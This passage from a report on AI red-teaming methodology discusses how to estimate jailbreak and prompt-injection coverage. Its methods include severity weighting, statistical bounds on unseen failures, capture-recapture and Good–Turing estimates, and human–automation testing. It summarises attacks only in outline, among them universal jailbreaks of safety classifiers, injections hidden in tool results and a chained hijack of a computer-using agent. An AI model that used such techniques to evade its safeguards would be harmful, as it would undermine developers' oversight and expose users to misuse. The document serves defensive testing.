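The same narrow training also made the model safer against most other attacks, though many still succeeded. The average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. Each kind of fixed attack had at most 420 test cases, so the five-point rise for one family could be partly due to chance.

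He and colleagues then rewarded their attacker for using new strategies. A language model described the strategy in each attack, and a judge scored how well a dictionary of earlier strategies explained it, with poorly explained attacks earning more reward. The team divided the run into five phases and trained a new defender on the attacks from each. An unseen attack succeeded 50% of the time against the first phase's defender and 20% against the last phase's. Without the reward, its success rate rose from 20% to 25%. The drop in the rewarded run was large partly because its first defender was so weak, and the two runs' final results differ by only five points.

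Most of the other evidence that Damianakis and Psounis gather supports the same conclusion. In jailbreak research, models trained on a wider range of attack skills resisted unseen attacks better, even with the same amount of training data. Anthropic found that teaching a model to spot injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text a user had pasted. The defence SecAlign is a partial counterexample. Its developers trained it on two simple types of attack and reported that it resisted stronger, unseen ones, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

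A safety test can also be misleading if its attacker underuses an effective narrow attack. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to disguise the injection as another turn in the conversation. The general attacker was free to use that technique but evidently didn't use it as effectively as it could have.

### Weighting by severity

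All of these measures can treat an insult and a leaked address as equally important. Severity-weighted coverage corrects for this:

weighted coverage = (total weight of the cells reached) / (total weight of all cells)

The weights could come from a scale like the one that Anthropic drafted in 2026 for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

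- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the risk, but they cannot lower it.

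Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, but doesn't specify the multiplier. For the shop, suppose an insult, a wrongly promised refund and a leaked address are on three consecutive levels, from least to most serious. If each level is four times as serious as the one below, the cells in the three rows have weights of 1, 4 and 16, and the grid totals 84. On the original grid of 12 pairings, Ana's coverage is 18/84 (21%) and Ben's is 37/84 (44%). With a multiplier of two, their coverage is nearly equal, at 36% and 39%. With equal weights, Ana leads 50% to 33%.

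This example weights harms rather than jailbreaks because nobody can grade a jailbreak that hasn't been found. Anthropic's scale requires details of the specific jailbreak, so testers can use it to rank the jailbreaks they find but not to weight the empty cells.

What counts as severe is also debatable. Wei and colleagues grade each vulnerability from 1 to 10 on four dimensions, with a weight of 0.4 for severity and 0.2 each for breadth, novelty and reproducibility. A well-known failure with scores of 10, 8, 1 and 8 gets 7.4, while a less severe but novel one with 6, 9, 9 and 9 gets 7.8. Anthropic's discoverability axis does almost the opposite, giving full marks to a technique that is already public and zero to one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential. The scale can therefore rate a jailbreak that was hard for an expert to find below an equally powerful one that anyone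 could find.

Severity can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Before other tools could detect the flaw, the jailbreak would have been rated severe. Now that every scanner can find it, the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. A team that weights coverage by severity could therefore see its score change from one year to the next even if it ran no new attacks.

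## How can undiscovered failures be estimated?

Testers can estimate what they have missed from the failures they found, or from how close the target came to failing. Each method depends on an assumption about how the tests sampled the possible attacks. Neither method can count failures that the testers' attacks could not have reached.

### When testing finds nothing

Suppose the shop sends its chatbot 300 messages picked at random from real customers, and none of them gets an unauthorised refund. The failure rate may still be above zero. If it were 1%, all 300 messages would pass about 5% of the time (0.99^300), and a higher rate would make this result less likely. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. In general, zero failures in n independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

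*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to public safety tests. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, so a model that refuses them all gets an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still get a clean result 59% of the time.

The bound is too low if the trials aren't independent. Many requests in a test set are rewordings of each other, so 520 of them may carry much less information than 520 unrelated ones. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

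effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of requests in a family of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 requests give as much information as about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%.

A bigger problem is that the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test. If the shop's 300 messages included none in Welsh, an attacker who writes only in Welsh might succeed once in twenty attempts, five times the bound. More generally, Kaur points out that the inputs that trigger a weakness can be a tiny part of the test distribution but nearly all of what an attacker sends.

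Anthropic's tests for leaks of hidden reasoning show that the bound can be far off. The human experts sent about 102,200 requests before their first substantial leak. If they had stopped just before that leak and treated every request as an independent trial, they would have put the leak rate below one in 34,000. At that rate, 435 requests would have had about a 1% chance of producing a leak. Anvil, which adapts its requests to the target's replies, got its first leak on request 435.

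### What a clean result is worth

Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is p and that it is half of p. A clean result on n requests multiplies the odds of the higher rate by:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 requests and p at 1%, Λ is 0.07. Someone who started with even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7%. With p at 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%. The rarer the harm, the less a clean result means, as Kaur's figures for the number of requests needed show:

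| What a clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Come up less than 5% of the time if the rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur examined eight test sets, the largest with 2,100 items, and concludes that existing tests are big enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare ones. Even 100,000 requests could not halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000.

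Showing that one model is safer than another takes still more data. In Kaur's simulations, AdvBench detected a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 requests per model.

These calculations use assumed harm rates because developers have published few real ones. Kaur looked through nine documents in which developers described their models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials for a yes-or-no measure of harm.

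Kaur calculates that, at a harm rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 requests carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure would. Both results favour a lower rate, so this does not mean that the clean result could outweigh the failure. A model with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 requests, so even a single failure suggests a lower rate. A single failure favours the higher rate only when that rate is below about 0.27%, a reversal that Kaur acknowledges.

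### Counting a campaign as one trial

The same formula applies to experts and attacker models that adapt as they go, but a hundred messages from one expert, each based on the reply to the last, count as one trial because they aren't independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh copy of the attacker model.

The upper bound on undiscovered failures depends heavily on what counts as a trial. In Sharma and colleagues' study, 183 active testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype classifiers. If each tester counts as one trial, the upper bound is 3/183, so up to 1.6% of similar testers might succeed. Counting the 4,720 hours as trials would be careless, and would give a far more reassuring 0.06% per hour. Even 1.6% is too low if the testers shared ideas.

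One good campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Kaur gives an invented example in which a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, because an acceptable model is nine times as likely to withstand it. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also break the acceptable model 85% of the time, its failure cuts the odds by only a third. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that an attacker's failures are strong evidence that a model is safe.

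Testers can find out how often a campaign would break an unsafe model by running the campaign on a model with a known weakness. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how well their red teaming does on them.

### The chance that the next finding is new

When testing does find failures, how often each kind turned up is informative. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for using this in 1953, which he had developed with Alan Turing while they were breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the total number of findings, the Good–Turing estimate is:

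chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose the shop's testers have 200 successful attacks, 12 of which use a strategy that appears in no other attack. The estimate is 12/200, or 6%. This works because if you left out each attack in turn, its strategy would be missing from the other 199 in 12 of the 200 cases.

The 6% is a share of future successes, not a number of strategies. It could come from one undiscovered strategy that makes up 6% of successes or from 60 that make up 0.1% each.

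*Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) notes that the method works however common or rare the different kinds are. But the method requires findings to be independent draws from one unchanging source, which is rarely the case in red teaming. People tend to reuse an attack once it works. If the shop's testers resubmitted each of their 12 one-off attacks and all of them worked again, f₁ and the estimate would both drop to zero, even though nobody had explored anything new.

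The way researchers group attacks can have the same effect. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the clustering program required at least 15 attacks per cluster, so no cluster could contain only one attack. A Good–Turing estimate based on those clusters would therefore be zero, however much the search had missed.

The estimate may be more useful for deciding who should test next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes an algorithm that estimates, for each source, the chance that another request will find something new. Suppose two of Ana's last 100 successes and six of Ben's last 40 used strategies that appeared only once. Their estimates are 2% and 15%, so the shop should give the next hour to Ben.

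### Estimating from the overlap between two testers

Ecologists count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching more. If 50 marked fish go back into a pond and a tenth of the next catch has marks, the pond holds about 500 fish. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate the failures that two testers both missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, then:

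estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

In the earlier example, A found 30 failure regions and B found 12, including 8 that A also found. The estimated total is 30 × 12 / 8 = 45. Together they found 34, so an estimated 11 were missed by both.

Anthropic's comparison of attack strategies can be used for this calculation. According to 智东西, people used 48 strategies and Anvil used 36, with 30 in common, so together they used 54. The estimated total is 48 × 36 / 30, or about 58, which would leave only about four strategies undiscovered. This estimate illustrates the method and is not one of Anthropic's results, and there are good reasons to think that 58 is too low.

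The formula requires the two searches to be independent, meaning that Anvil is no more likely to find a strategy if people also found it. But Anthropic's researchers can give Anvil starting strategies, and Claude and the bounty hunters can draw on the same published jailbreaks. If Anvil found ten of the 30 shared strategies only because of such help, it would have 26 independent findings, 20 of them shared, and the estimated total would rise to 62.

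More generally, if Anvil's odds of finding a strategy are k times as high when people also found it, the number that neither found is k × 18 × 6 / 30, or 3.6k:

| k | Found by neither | Estimated total | Share already found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 4 | 58 | 94% |
| 2 | 7 | 61 | 88% |
| 5 | 18 | 72 | 75% |
| 10 | 36 | 90 | 60% |

The published counts fit every row equally well, so they can't show which is right.

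Even when two testers search independently, the estimate will be too low if some strategies are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 80 strategies, and each tester has a 90% chance of finding each of the 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each tester finds 40 strategies, and about 33 of these are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 49, only slightly more than the 47 they found together and far below the actual 80. The overlap is large because both testers found most of the easy strategies, and it provides almost no information about the hard ones.

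Claude drew the 54 clusters after the attacks, so a rare strategy could be hidden in a larger cluster. Broad clusters also increase the apparent overlap. If ten of the 30 shared clusters each combined a human strategy with a different Anvil strategy, only 20 would be shared, and the estimate would rise to 86. Cluster counts can also be unstable. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* reports 14 clusters of successful requests from a cautious version of its attacker and 24 from a more aggressive one, which had more successes to cluster, although both sets covered a comparable range of harms.

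One possible error would make the estimate too high instead of too low. The clusters came from samples of each side's attacks, and if the samples missed strategies that both sides used, the true overlap is larger than the measured one. This error seems unlikely to cancel out the other problems, but nobody can check without the full records.

The method fails most badly when two testers search in similar ways, because close agreement between them can reflect their similarity as much as their coverage. Suppose Anthropic ran Anvil twice, and each run used 36 strategies, with 34 in common. The estimated total would be 38, the same number that the two runs had found, so the search would look complete. But the human attacks show that at least 54 strategies exist.

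If Ana and Ben instead divide up the strategies in advance to avoid repeating each other's work, they will find few of the same failures, and the estimate will be far too high.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

A test that produces no harmful replies does not distinguish a query with a one-in-a-million chance of producing one from a query with a one-in-ten chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish such queries by measuring each one's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it will show the behaviour in question. For a specific harmful sentence, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, so they can measure a one-in-a-million chance without generating a million replies.

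Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Statistical theory about extreme values predicts a line like this for many kinds of data.
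4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The tenfold increase in queries has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have a probability of 10^−2, and the riskiest in 100,000 will produce the behaviour one time in ten, even though a test with 1,000 queries would almost certainly not have produced it at all.

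Large numbers of low-risk queries can also add up to a high risk, just as repeated tries at a single request can.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with generated requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten.

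Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The team also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap attacker model that could send many queries and an expensive one that could send fewer. These choices were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the results differed by more than a factor of 100, the choices were right 79% of the time. In one case, the forecasts correctly predicted that the cheap model would do better with ten times as many queries, even though the expensive model's results improved faster with each additional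 query.

Like the 3/n bound, the method requires the test queries and later queries to come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test it on attackers who adapt. Someone must also name a behaviour before its probability can be measured, so the method can forecast how often a known kind of failure will occur but cannot reveal an unknown kind.

### When discoveries level off

A discovery curve plots the number of distinct failures found against testing effort. It usually rises quickly and then flattens. The curve may flatten because the method has stopped producing new kinds of tests, so a flat curve does not show that testers have found nearly every failure.

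Suppose an attacker model can produce 20 strategies that work on a target, and each attempt has a 1% chance of exposing each one. After 500 attempts, it will have found more than 99% of them on average. The number of strategies found will level off at 20 whether the target is vulnerable to 20 strategies or 200.

Several discovery curves have flattened because the search method had reached its limit, while failures remained. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search stopped improving after breaking 69% of the agent scenarios, but people broke all of them. People spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and found only one fully successful attack. AISI later broke the classifiers with Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method whose only feedback was whether each input was blocked.

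Anthropic's cyber tests provide a weaker example. 智东西 reports that two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Anvil broke every combination of task and model endpoint within hours, but those successes were on individual tasks, so they don't show that it found a universal jailbreak.

Testers can distinguish the two explanations by switching to a very different method once the curve flattens. If the new method quickly finds more failures, the old one was exhausted. If it finds nothing, the case for safety is stronger, provided the new method can find failures in a model known to have them.

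Researchers can estimate how many flaws a method has missed by planting known flaws and measuring the share it finds. One of Anthropic's auditing agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. If a method with the same success rate stopped finding new flaws after 14 real ones, the estimated total would be 14 / 0.7 = 20, with six still undiscovered. This assumes real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. If the method finds only 35% of real flaws, the total is 40 and it has missed 26.

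## How do the two approaches work together?

In most combinations researchers have tested, people supply the starting ideas and judge the results, while models turn the ideas into large numbers of attacks. These combinations produce more successful attacks and spread them over more topics. There is much less evidence that they find kinds of failure that people or models alone would miss.

Mulla and colleagues recommend that people devise the initial strategy and then use programs to explore it systematically. Their Crucible data offer little support for this, because users who relied entirely on programs did better than those who also worked by hand. But users may have combined the two methods mainly on challenges they found hard.

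### Multiplying prompts that people wrote

Seed2Harvest applies this division of labour to image generators. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) started from a public contest in which contestants looked for harmless-sounding prompts that produced unsafe pictures and noted the strategy behind each one. The researchers chose 1,000 of these prompts, split evenly between bias, hate, sexual content and violence, and condensed the contestants' notes into seven strategies, such as vague wording or replacing one country with another.

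Four language models then each wrote five variants of every prompt for every strategy, and a program kept four dissimilar ones from each batch of 20. This produced 28 variants per prompt, for a total of 27,650 after some refusals. The computing took about 12 hours, compared with months for the contest.

Five image models then generated a picture for each variant, and three automatic filters checked the pictures. The percentages below are the shares of pictures each filter flagged.

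| Source of the prompts | NudeNet (nudity) | Stable Diffusion's filter (mainly sexual content) | Q16 (broader harms) | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Models with a human prompt but no strategy | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Models with a strategy but no human prompt | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Models with both (Seed2Harvest) | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues call the success rates of the human and expanded prompts comparable. The average over the three filters barely changes (25% to 26%), but two rates fell and one more than doubled. The rates for the two filters that focus on sexual content moved in opposite directions, so it is hard to say whether the expanded prompts are stronger or weaker. The comparison also favours the human prompts, because contestants had already picked out the pictures from those prompts as unsafe.

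Place names were more diverse in the expanded set than in the human prompts, with a spread equivalent to about 179 equally common places, up from about 39 (2 raised to the reported entropies of 7.48 and 5.28). Some of this increase was a result of the method, since the expanded set is 28 times as large and one of the seven strategies was to swap place names.

It is less clear whether cultural insight survived. Quaye and colleagues warn that the language models learned mostly from English text and may fall back on stereotypes. The filters can't show whether the insight survived either, because they check one picture at a time and some biases are visible only across a set. In the paper's example of bias, the prompt "Friday prayers" produced only pictures of Muslims, although other faiths also hold Friday services.

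In a later version of the work, *Bridging the Scale Gap*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) repeated the expansion on three sets of prompts. Geographic and demographic coverage increased about twentyfold on average, and success rates were again comparable to those of the human prompts.

All seven strategies came from people, and the models applied them in new settings, including some pairings of strategy and harm that the researchers had marked as gaps in the human data. Anthropic's researchers can likewise give Anvil starting strategies. One red teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) argued that human experts have to do this "cold-start" in any field that has no data or templates yet.

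### Giving testers an automated assistant

ARES, a tool from the British AI company Faculty, keeps the expert involved throughout. The expert names a topic, and the tool writes opening questions, plays the attacker in whole conversations with the target, and rates the results. It then uses the highest-rated conversations to write the next batch of questions. The expert reads the most worrying conversations and can take over any of them from any point.

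*Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes Faculty's test of ARES with seven biologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The biologists attacked two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, once with ARES and once through an ordinary chat window, in varying order. They generated hundreds of conversations with ARES and a median of five per session by hand, though some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages.

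Clarke takes the difference as a sign of broader coverage. But Faculty counted conversations rather than distinct risks, and Clarke says that measuring coverage explicitly is still an open problem. Severity scores generally rose with ARES, though not all the increases were statistically significant. The most consistent increase was in the target models' willingness to help with dangerous aims, and it was significant for both models.

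Volume alone could explain much of this. If one conversation in 50 draws a seriously harmful answer, a biologist who holds five has a 10% chance of seeing one, while 200 conversations give a 98% chance. The result is still useful to a developer, but it doesn't show that the tool's questions were better than the biologists'. The test also involved only seven people, and Faculty both built the tool and ran the test. Faculty has yet to establish whether ARES works on models with strong safeguards. The biologists still found manual work better for creative or highly contextual questions, and their trust in the automatic ratings was mixed.

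A larger experiment shows coverage more clearly. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students attacked a shopping assistant for 12 minutes with help from an AI model and 12 minutes without. The model suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted the reports. With its help, the average success rate was 14.2% instead of 4.0%, and the average student tried 3.3 strategies instead of 2.5.

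As a group, however, the students had already tried every listed strategy and targeted every listed type of failure without help. The assistant mainly increased the number of students who tried a given strategy, from a median of 10 to 21.5. A small team would probably gain more coverage from such help than a crowd would.

The assistant also influenced what the students wrote and how they judged it. One said that after using a few suggestions, "I started to write my own prompts that followed a similar style." If many testers do this, they will miss more of the same failures. The students decided for themselves whether an attack had succeeded, but when they had help, they saw the model's verdict first. When the model flagged a failure, they gave it the same category as the model 96% of the time. Some of the increase in success may therefore come from a change in judging. Ruling that out would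 require reviewers who didn't know which attacks were made with the assistant available.

In the user studies behind *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), people chose which topics to test, and a language model generated 80% of the failures found in one task and 64% in the other. Because both contributed, counting who wrote each successful attack doesn't show who contributed more.

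### What deeper access adds

Better information about the target can also improve a tester's hypotheses. Anthropic gave government teams at the UK's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on how the safeguards worked and where they had failed, and live scores from its classifiers.

When the shop's chatbot declines to promise a refund, an outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter stopped it. If an unprotected copy of the model readily makes the promise, the filter is the only barrier, and the tester can concentrate on it. If the filter's written rules cover refunds but not store credit, the tester can try asking for store credit. Live scores let the tester drop a wrong explanation after a few attempts instead of a few hundred.

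At Anthropic, the government teams found a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing the single flaw. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker universal jailbreak into an effective one, much as Seed2Harvest's models extended existing prompts.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access and gives a good example of an attack that testers found by reasoning and that a simple search would probably have missed. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. A search that scores each step separately could easily have discarded the two flaws as worthless. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent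 itself to help find them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that its evaluations benefited from the access. But none of these accounts compares testers who had the access with similar testers who didn't, so they can't show how much it helped. OpenAI also notes that real attackers lack these advantages. For instance, it had switched off account bans for the British team. By the end of the work, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. A failure found with these advantages is still real, but it deserves a lower severity rating than one anybody could find.

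### Where to spend the next hour

A team with both programs and experts has to divide its time between them. If it wants to find the most serious failures it doesn't yet know about, it should spend each hour where it expects the most severity-weighted new failures:

expected yield = successes per hour × share that are new × average severity of the new ones

Finding new kinds of failure matters because the hundredth example of a known failure adds little. Work gathered in the AutoPI paper also suggests that training a model on a narrow range of attacks can leave gaps in its defences. The team can use the Good–Turing method to estimate the share of findings that are new, counting only kinds of failure that one source has found once and no other source has found.

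For the shop, an insult has a weight of 1, a wrongly promised refund 4 and a leaked address 16. Its program gets 40 successes an hour. At first, half are new and their average weight is 2, for an expected yield of 40 × 0.5 × 2 = 40. The share that are new halves with each hour the program runs. The experts get two successes an hour, but 75% are new and their average weight is 8, for a yield of 12. After they have worked for an hour, 60% are new and the yield drops to 9.6.

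| Hour | Program's expected yield | Experts' expected yield | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 12 | Program |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | Program |
| 3 | 10 | 12 | Experts |
| 4 | 10 | 9.6 | Program |
| 5 | 5 | 9.6 | Experts |

In the third hour the program still succeeds 20 times as often as the experts, so a team that looked only at successes would never switch. Without the severity weights, a team would switch in the fifth hour. If an hour of the experts' time costs ten times as much as an hour of the program's, the team should compare yield per pound, and on that measure the program stays ahead until the seventh hour.

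Choosing the best source each hour isn't always optimal when the sources overlap. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* gives a counterexample with three sources and two requests. The first source always finds failure 1. The second finds failure 1 or failure 2, with a 40% chance of each, and the third does the same with failures 1 and 3. The hour-by-hour rule uses the first source first and finds 1.4 failures on average, while using the second and third sources would find 1.44. The loss is small here, and the paper proves that the rule is the best possible on average when the sources don't overlap. A poor choice also does limited damage, because the failures that the better source would have found can still be found later.

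Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested a related rule on 824 recorded runs of an airline's customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. They weighted failures from 1, for looking something up, to 5, for an irreversible action. With a limit of 50 runs, their rule found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that they could have found with perfect foresight, compared with 25% when they spread the runs evenly. But their total counts every repeat failure of the same scenario, so a rule can score well by repeatedly choosing a few bad scenarios. The test supports weighting failures by severity and learning from earlier results, but provides little evidence about finding new failures.

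Past success rates also become unreliable when the target changes. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) ranked 30 published jailbreaks by their past success and tried them in that order on GPT-5.2. It also tested a ranking by a language model that considered how each attack worked as well as its past success. Without added defences, the language model's ranking raised the success rate of the first attempt from 36% to 39%. The gain was 19 percentage points with a defence that tries to reconstruct the user's real intent, but two points with a safety classifier. Understanding how an attack works can therefore be most useful just after defences change, when the record of past successes is out of date.

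*Red-Bandit* (2025) uses a similar rule to choose among styles of automated attack, and suggests that such a rule could also choose among whole methods, including human red teaming.

### Failures with no expected yield

One objection is that nobody can calculate the expected yield for an unknown kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate covers only failures that the existing sources can reach, and the severity of past findings may be a poor guide to the severity of future ones. If the shop's program and its experts only type messages, the calculation leaves out any failure that depends on a photographed receipt, and a shop that followed the rule strictly would never look for one.

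A team can reserve a fixed share of its time, say four hours in every 40, for open exploration. The algorithm in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* does something similar by adding a bonus to the estimate for any source it has rarely tried. But the bonus helps only with sources already on the list, while the reserved hours can go to a new tester, a new kind of input or someone with no assigned goal.

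The right share of exploration is a matter of judgement. One rule that Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested spent a fixed 10% of its runs on random scenarios. At 300 runs it had found 82% of the possible total, compared with 90% for rules that explored less as evidence accumulated. This favours reducing exploration over time, but all the rules chose among 70 known scenarios. Each run adds evidence about those scenarios but may add none about failures outside the list.

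The shop can at least work out how many points it gives up by reserving time for exploration. Once both sources yield about 5 points an hour, reserving four hours means giving up about 20 points. A failure one level more serious than a leaked address would be worth 64, so the reserve is worthwhile if it has at least about a 31% chance of finding one. The shop can't know that chance, but it can decide whether it is willing to give up 20 points to look. It should decide before testing starts, because in any particular hour the known failures will seem the safer choice.
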